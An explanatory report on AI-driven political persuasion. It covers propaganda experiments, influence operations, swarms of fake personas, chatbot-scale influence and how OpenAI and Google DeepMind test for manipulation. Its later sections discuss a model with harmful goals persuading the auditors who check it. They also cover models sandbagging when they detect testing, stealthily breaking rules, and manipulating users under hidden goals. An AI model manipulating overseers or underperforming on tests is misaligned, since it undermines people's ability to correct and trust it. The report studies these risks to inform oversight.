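In a close national election, 57,000 votes could matter, but only if they were in closely contested states. In a state with 5 million adults, showing the Meta ad to half of them would persuade about 1,100 people. Running the ad again wouldn't persuade another 1,100, since those most willing to chat would already have done so.

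### Cheap propaganda and scarce attention

Many warnings about AI concern written propaganda, which AI can produce in huge quantities at almost no cost. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested how well it works. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, then had it write three new versions.

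In December 2021, 8,221 Americans read some of these articles and said whether they agreed with certain claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. Of the people who hadn't read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda.

With better-written prompts, GPT-3 did about as well as the propagandists, at 46.4%. Goldstein and colleagues also report 52.7% for the best of the three versions on each topic, which would beat the original. But they used the same survey results to pick the best versions, so some of those articles probably scored highest by luck. A propagandist would have to choose before seeing any results.

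An increase of 19 people in a hundred is far larger than the effects of campaign ads on votes. But the claims were mostly about obscure foreign policy issues, on which few readers would have had an opinion, and the researchers asked about them right after people had read an article arguing for them. The researchers also made sure that people saw the article, which a propagandist can't do.

AI's main advantage for a propagandist is cost. Later models may write better propaganda, but older propaganda could already persuade the people who read it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes another experiment, in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. They scored 0.92 at recognizing false tweets by humans and 0.89 at recognizing false tweets by GPT-3, a small but real difference.

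Goldstein and colleagues expect this to let a propagandist publish the same story in many different wordings, which would be harder to detect than copies of one article. They add that the propagandist could put the money saved on writers into fake accounts and convincing websites.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied stories from other sites word for word. It then began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from sources such as Fox News with a slant against Ukraine and the US government. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes about its instructions.

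After DC Weekly switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else about the operation changed at the same time, but AI seems to have made it more productive without lowering the quality of its articles.

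It's less clear whether the extra articles brought the site more readers. DC Weekly's biggest successes were invented stories, such as one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. That is useful to a propagandist, but a 2.4-fold increase in articles doesn't show that the site's influence grew by the same amount.

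Other operations have been much less successful. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models described five. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

These reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and more skilful ones might be harder to catch. They are also mostly about posts, while Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports of covert operations that use AI to hold conversations with people. But if cheap text were enough to win an audience, some of these operations should have found one. Goldstein has warned against assuming that a campaign works just because it uses AI, according to ISPR's *Study: AI propaganda is dangerously persuasive*.

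In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier predicted most of this, arguing that more misinformation will have little effect unless people want more than they can already find. The internet is already full of it, and most of it goes unread. A small group of very active users with strong partisan views or little trust in institutions reads most of the rest. AI can greatly increase the number of articles without giving people more time to read them.

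They make the same argument about quality. Most people see so little misinformation that making it more appealing would barely affect them. AI can also improve reliable news, which is far more common. They cite an estimate that misinformation would outweigh reliable content only if AI increased its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content.

The cost figures for chatbots support the view that reaching people is the expensive part. Running the model cost Chen and colleagues about 5 cents per conversation, out of a total of $2.39 to $3.68. Even if AI were free, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by only $1.

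Simon, Altay and Mercier note that their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI could do more harm elsewhere. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) also expect AI to have limited effects on public opinion, but make an exception for groups with few resources. A government that already employs hundreds of propagandists gains little from cheaper writing, while a small group that couldn't afford to hire any might gain a lot.

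### Swarms of fake people

A more sophisticated operation might use AI to create the appearance of a crowd. In January 2026, 22 researchers and public figures warned about this in *Science*. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), describes "swarms" of AI agents that each run a fake persona and work together across social networks. Unlike older bots, which posted identical messages and were fairly easy to spot, these personas could join real communities, behave like ordinary members and adjust to how people respond.

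According to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the main danger is that people will see widespread agreement where there is none and change their opinions to fit in. A reader might dismiss one stranger's view of a new tax but take it more seriously if most of a local parents' group seems to share it.

This is a better reason to worry about cheap volume than the prospect of endless fake articles, because the accounts could increase both the effect per person and the reach. They could make each message more persuasive by surrounding it with apparent agreement, and more people might see it, since platforms often show people posts that already have many replies. Repetition may also help. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that people tend to judge a claim as more likely to be true after seeing it several times. Campaigns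 have long exploited this by posting the same text from many accounts, and AI can reword it each time so that the accounts look independent.

But a swarm also has to get into the communities where real people talk. Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks on digital platforms to become stricter as AI improves, which would make thousands of convincing accounts more expensive to maintain. Some operations in OpenAI's report tried a crude version of this tactic by replying to their own posts, but real users didn't join in.

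The warning in *Science* is about what AI could soon do, and it doesn't measure how many opinions a swarm would change. The group behind it also writes that the effect of swarms is not predetermined. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still describes the full capabilities of swarms as emerging. It suggests that models' weaker command of some languages may limit fully automated campaigns there.

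The formula also leaves out some of the harms listed in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, including coordinated harassment and attempts to fill the internet with propaganda so that future AI models will learn from it. Harassment can drive a journalist off a platform without persuading anyone, and propaganda in training data would influence people through a chatbot they already trust.

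### A chatbot people already use

The argument from scarce attention doesn't apply well to a chatbot that people open every day. Chen and colleagues' cost model leaves this case out, since they had to pay for every conversation. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier briefly considered chatbots that form relationships with people and then mislead them, but set the idea aside as entirely speculative. It is less speculative now that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. Bailey and Torres (2025) also observe in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that chatbots are increasingly replacing search engines.

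Whoever controls such a chatbot doesn't need to recruit anyone. If it has 100 million users and persuades a net 1 in a hundred of them, the result is

100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000 people

One in a hundred is about 17 times the estimate for the national Meta campaign, at almost no cost per person. It is also roughly what Kalla found after eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which looks reassuring when measured per person. Kalla's figure is an average over all users, so it already allows for people who never brought the topic up.

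This would require the effect to be real, and Kalla's experiment was too small to distinguish it from zero. Detecting it would take about 40,000 people per group. A company with 100 million users could easily run an experiment of that size, but outside researchers would struggle to afford one. An effect could therefore matter even if almost every academic study is too small to detect it.

A referendum campaign would also have fewer people to persuade. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever view each person held, so it could potentially change anyone's mind. A campaign tries to move everyone to the same side, and if opinion is evenly split, half of the users are already there. This cuts the million to about 500,000. Changing votes for a candidate would probably be even harder.

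The influence would also have to go undetected or continue after people found out, which would be difficult. A chatbot that argues for one side in millions of conversations leaves a record of each one, and any journalist can ask it questions and compare the answers. The people running DC Weekly failed to keep their instructions secret on their own website. A company caught doing this would lose users to competitors, so it has a good reason not to try. Leaving out inconvenient facts would be harder to notice than open argument but would probably persuade fewer people.

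The most plausible danger may therefore come from someone who doesn't fear losing customers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* warns that malicious actors could take control of AI systems that people rely on for political information. Nyhan and colleagues worry about governments that build their preferred account of events into the models they control. A government that also blocks foreign chatbots wouldn't have to worry about users switching, and they might never see a different answer.

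The influence could also last longer than that of a single conversation, because the chatbot can keep returning to the subject. But repetition may not make the effect grow. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues note in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that researchers and commentators have mostly assumed that the effects of partisan media add up over repeated exposure, and they set out to test this. Kalla's study allowed eight weeks for effects to accumulate, but people may use the same chatbot for years.

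### When both sides use AI

Survey experiments usually compare a persuasive message with no message, but in an election, opposing campaigns both try to persuade voters. Suppose two candidates each use chatbots to hold 100,000 conversations, and each chatbot changes 1.5 votes per hundred conversations. Each campaign gains 1,500 votes from the other, so the election result stays the same, even though an experiment would correctly find that both chatbots work.

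If two candidates' models each talk to 100,000 voters, and one changes 2 votes in a hundred while the other changes 1.5, the candidate with the better model wins over 2,000 voters and loses 1,500. The net gain of 500 votes comes from the other candidate, so the margin between them changes by 1,000. When both sides have equal reach, the difference between the two models' effects per person therefore matters again. A campaign would gain more from having twice as many conversations than from using a model that is a third better.

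Competition won't always be equal. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rich companies, campaigns and states could benefit most because they can pay for the best systems and use them more widely. They also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists who can't afford professional campaigners. Which of these happens depends largely on the cost of reaching people, which AI has not reduced much.

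Even if every campaign has the same AI, the companies that supply it have an advantage that no rival campaign can cancel. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, a company can decide which positions its models will argue for. If the leading models all helped one side of a referendum and refused to help the other, only one campaign could use AI to persuade people, even though both had equal access to it.

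Audience size hardly matters for some uses of persuasion outside elections. A scammer can make a good living from a few victims, and would find it worth paying $500 to persuade someone with $50,000 in savings. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that an AI system with harmful goals could influence the people responsible for checking it. There might be only a handful of them, and their job would be to read what it writes, so effect per person would be the right measure of that risk.

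## What the revisions mean for forecasts and company safety rules

On October 25, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted on social media that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He thought this might lead to strange outcomes but did not elaborate, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure*. Others expected personalization to be the main danger, or persuasiveness to rise steeply as models grew. All three forecasts can now be checked against the experiments, which also bear on the safety rules that companies and governments wrote while the evidence was still changing.

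### Altman's forecast

If "superhuman" means better than human experts at changing opinions in a text conversation, Altman's prediction came true within three years. The 2026 experiments with experts support this even when AI is compared with individual persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who tried to persuade participants in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, moved opinions by 9.9 points, 4 points less than AI did. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, so it could hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

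AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among participants who initially disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The "well before" part is harder to judge because there is no agreed test for superhuman general intelligence. Some evidence suggests that persuasion hasn't improved faster than other abilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the new model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, set at the level of an experienced professional, while its predecessors had solved 6. The same report found no significant improvement in the model's ability to manipulate people.

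Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in elections and influence operations and found almost none. This doesn't refute Altman, who said only that strange outcomes might happen. The idea remains popular in the industry. Tadepalli quotes an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that very persuasive superintelligences would win over many people, possibly including himself.

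### Personalization and model size

The forecast about personalization has proved the least accurate. Models can use personal data to persuade people slightly better, by less than half a point in the British experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* suggests that studies disagree partly because they define and carry out personalization differently, so a method that nobody has tested properly might still work. But the original fear was about profiles like those Cambridge Analytica claimed to exploit, and there is little evidence that these make AI much more persuasive.

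Newer models are more persuasive, as some people predicted, but size explains less of the improvement than they expected. Making models larger helps, with diminishing returns, while differences in post-training and instructions can matter as much as a hundredfold increase in computation.

Persuasive small models are a problem for laws that use computation to decide which models to regulate. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with such laws, and the framework depends on their thresholds. A computation threshold makes sense for abilities that only the largest models have, but it would miss a model like the 8-billion-parameter Llama in the British experiments, which matched a version of GPT-4o once a second model picked its most persuasive replies.

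### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI included persuasion as one of four risk categories in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. The others were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each risk from low to critical. It later gave its o1 model a medium rating for persuasion, based mainly on how persuasive people found the model's writing.

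The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025, removed persuasion. It also removed the low and medium ratings, because they had played no operational part in the company's work. The rating for o1 had therefore probably made little practical difference.

Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm
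- tests can measure the ability
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- existing tools could not already cause the same harm at that scale or cost
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy

The company said persuasion did not fit these criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It said it would handle the rest by enforcing its ban on using its products for political campaigning and by investigating misuse.

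Later evidence partly supports this decision. Most of the attitude change in the experiments faded within months, so a single wave of persuasion is usually reversible. A chatbot that shifts opinions on pensions also seems unlikely to kill thousands of people. But an election result can stand for years after voters have changed their minds again. AI can also hold conversations for a few cents each, which human persuaders can't do, so it arguably meets the criterion about existing tools.

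OpenAI's decision to also leave persuasion off the new framework's second list is harder to defend. That list, called Research Categories, was for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could contribute to severe harm and need more study, and persuasion seems an obvious candidate. The list touches on persuasion only in a category for long tasks without human direction, which includes successful social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or information.

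In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument for removing persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He had also asked OpenAI's model o3 about the argument, and its answer described the reasoning as coherent but unconvincing and included a recommendation to put persuasion back. Shyam Krishna, who researches AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

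Much of this disagreement is about which kind of persuasion to worry about. A framework for extreme risks could reasonably leave out misleading campaign messages, because voters can recover from them, and still include an AI talking people into giving it more power, because they may not be able to recover from that.

### Persuasion returns through regulation

A year later, OpenAI (2026) brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation," one of four risks covered by its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI published the framework on May 28, 2026, to explain how it complies with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

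This document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. It includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so it seems to have brought persuasion back because of the law, not because it changed its mind.

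The listing doesn't yet commit OpenAI to much. The company defines three levels of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. It estimates how likely and how severe the other three risks are, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It believes monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

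A good argument for monitoring is that a company can see when a group of accounts starts producing thousands of political posts, while a survey experiment can't show how many people an influence operation will reach. But monitoring works only for models that run on the company's own computers, and it may detect a campaign only after people have read the messages. And a conversation in which a chatbot gives a voter 30 one-sided facts may look like ordinary help with politics.

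According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. But researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so any test before release has to rely on minor changes in opinions and small sums of money.

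### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a Critical Capability Level. A Critical Capability Level is a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections.

A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this would reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps this wording and still labels the level exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

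Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold in November 2025. Of 610 people recruited through Prolific, 421 talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics. The other 189 read flashcards with arguments on the topic. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures but was not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well below the threshold.

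The comparison between models is weak evidence. Even if each model had talked to 421 people, Lehr's rule of thumb implies that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 percentage points or more on an evenly split yes/no question. In the American experiment of November 2025, the most and least persuasive of four leading chatbots differed by 7 points. The test would probably miss an improvement of that size between versions of a model.

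It's also unclear how Google DeepMind gets from the results to its conclusion. The threshold is about severe harm to society, whereas the test measures how much more often people change their minds after a chat than after reading flashcards. The company gave no figure for how large this difference would have to be to trigger an alert, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was close to triggering one.

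Other developers have started to test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes it in an assessment of dangerous abilities, alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

### Nine studies of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes Google DeepMind's method more fully. The researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, others divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, and others chose between two invented food supplements.

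In each study, about a third of participants read one-sided flashcards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The rest talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive and was given no advice to manipulate. This table compares the models' results with those of the flashcards.

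| Subject | Opinions | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model did better | More people were willing to sign a petition, with no clear change in donations |
| Finance | Both did better | More people invested a bonus, with no clear change in requests for a financial adviser |
| Health | The manipulative version changed more minds, while the other was worse at strengthening existing preferences | No clear change |

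On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. But the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy. A company that only counted manipulative replies would therefore have rated the manipulative version as far more dangerous.

This result fits the British finding that models persuade mainly by supplying many claims. It also shows a gap in rules about manipulation. A chatbot that sends a voter dozens of accurate but carefully selected facts may influence them more than one that appeals to fear, yet many people would call sending those facts ordinary persuasion.

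Results from India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Google DeepMind sensibly concludes that findings from one region may not apply to another. But the comparisons cover how often people changed their answers or took an action, and they include the flashcard group, so some of the gap could reflect how people respond to surveys rather than how strongly AI affects them.

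*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the materials as the first validated toolkit for measuring AI manipulation in the real world, but it also notes that behavior in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside it. Survey experiments differ from everyday use, so this caveat deserves more weight than the claim to measure real-world manipulation.

### What a useful threshold would measure

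A threshold should include actions as well as opinions, since the petition experiments suggest that one can be a poor predictor of the other. Google DeepMind's tests measure actions, but the stakes are small. Giving up part of a $3 bonus shows that people are willing to act, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would change a medical treatment or move their savings.

How many users are exposed matters even more. Suppose model A moves opinions by 15 points in a conversation about politics, but the subject comes up with only 2% of its users. Model B moves opinions by 8 points but often brings politics up, so it has such conversations with 20% of its users. Averaged across all users, A's effect is 0.3 points and B's is 1.6. In a test that assigns everyone a conversation, A would appear nearly twice as dangerous, but B would have about five times as much influence in everyday use.

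The test should also cover more than one conversation and include a later survey. Kalla's experiment shows that eight weeks is practical. But measuring a small effect in everyday use takes tens of thousands of people, which is too expensive to repeat for every new model. A company could first run a short test with assigned conversations, then start a longer one only if the model was much more persuasive than earlier models. The short test would give a rough upper limit on the effect of one conversation, although it couldn't rule out an effect that builds up over months.

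Testers also need to try hard to make the model persuasive. A company that tested GPT-5 with only the information prompt would have found about half the effect that a plain instruction produced. For the dangers it does track, OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of a model, including by further training if the model is public. The same standard would make sense for persuasion.

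A model might also hold back if it detects that it is being tested. In its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance. A persuasion test needs a similar check, since an instruction to argue for a random position on pensions is good evidence that the model is in a study.

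Even a perfect measurement wouldn't determine where to set the threshold. A shift of one person in a hundred might be harmless for opinions about museum opening hours but decide a close referendum. Regulators and companies would have to say which decisions they want to protect and how much extra influence they would accept.

### Companions and personal agents

The experiments are weak evidence about how persuasive an AI system could be to people who talk to it every day for years. Some people treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, and others let an agent handle their email or shopping. These users already give the system the attention that campaigns struggle to get, and they may trust it more than they would trust any stranger.

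Even AI companions may have only moderate effects. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a general chatbot barely changed participants' political views, and a companion that constantly promoted a candidate might damage the trust that made it influential. But a general chatbot is quite different from a companion that has comforted someone through a divorce. If that companion said it would be disappointed by a decision, the user might give in without hearing any new facts.

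Agents can also influence people's decisions without persuading them, for example by showing a user three insurance policies and leaving out the cheapest. Attitude ratings would not measure this effect. King writes that Google DeepMind plans to study how audio, video, images and agents' abilities affect manipulation, and is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs.

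### A developer that tilts its own model

Company safety rules mostly address outsiders who misuse a model. Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as misuse, and says that background checks and access restrictions are enough to handle insiders who might exploit such abilities. Those controls could stop a rogue engineer from changing how a model answers political questions, but not the company's leaders or a government giving them orders.

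Kalla's experiment is fairly close to the case of a slanted chatbot, and the small effect it found is the best reason to think such a chatbot would have limited influence. But even a tiny effect could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

The tilt might also be accidental, since training could give a model a consistent preference that nobody chose. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Altman worries more about accidental AI persuasion than about a deliberate takeover. Monitoring for malicious users wouldn't catch an accidental tilt, because the users wouldn't be doing anything wrong. Outside researchers could look for one by asking each new version the same political questions and publishing how the answers change.

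### Persuading the people in charge of the AI

The experiments also didn't test whether a model with harmful goals could sway the people who check it. For example, an auditor might have to read a model's explanation of its own strange behavior and decide whether the behavior was a harmless mistake.

In some ways, the survey results apply better to auditors than to voters, because auditors, like the survey participants, have to read what the model writes. Auditors may also lack the time to check dozens of technical claims. Expertise might not protect them much. In the expert experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. The quiz may be the closest comparison, because people earned money for right answers and Claude still made them less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

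Quiz takers had no good way to check what Claude told them and no particular reason to suspect it. Auditors, however, can read logs, run tests, ask colleagues and take a week to decide. They can also demand brief answers and refuse to continue until they have checked the claims. That would probably help, although AI limited to short, slow replies still matched the coached debaters.

Average effects are also a poor guide to this risk. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of talking an auditor into a wrong decision each time it tries. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

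1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If three auditors had to agree and made their mistakes independently, the chance of success on each attempt would fall to 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. But they might all read the same convincing explanation and make the same mistake, so they would need to examine the evidence separately before hearing from the model.

Google DeepMind does test for a related ability it calls stealth, for example by checking whether a model can break rules without an automatic system catching it. These tests don't show whether the model could talk its way out of trouble after a person had noticed something wrong.
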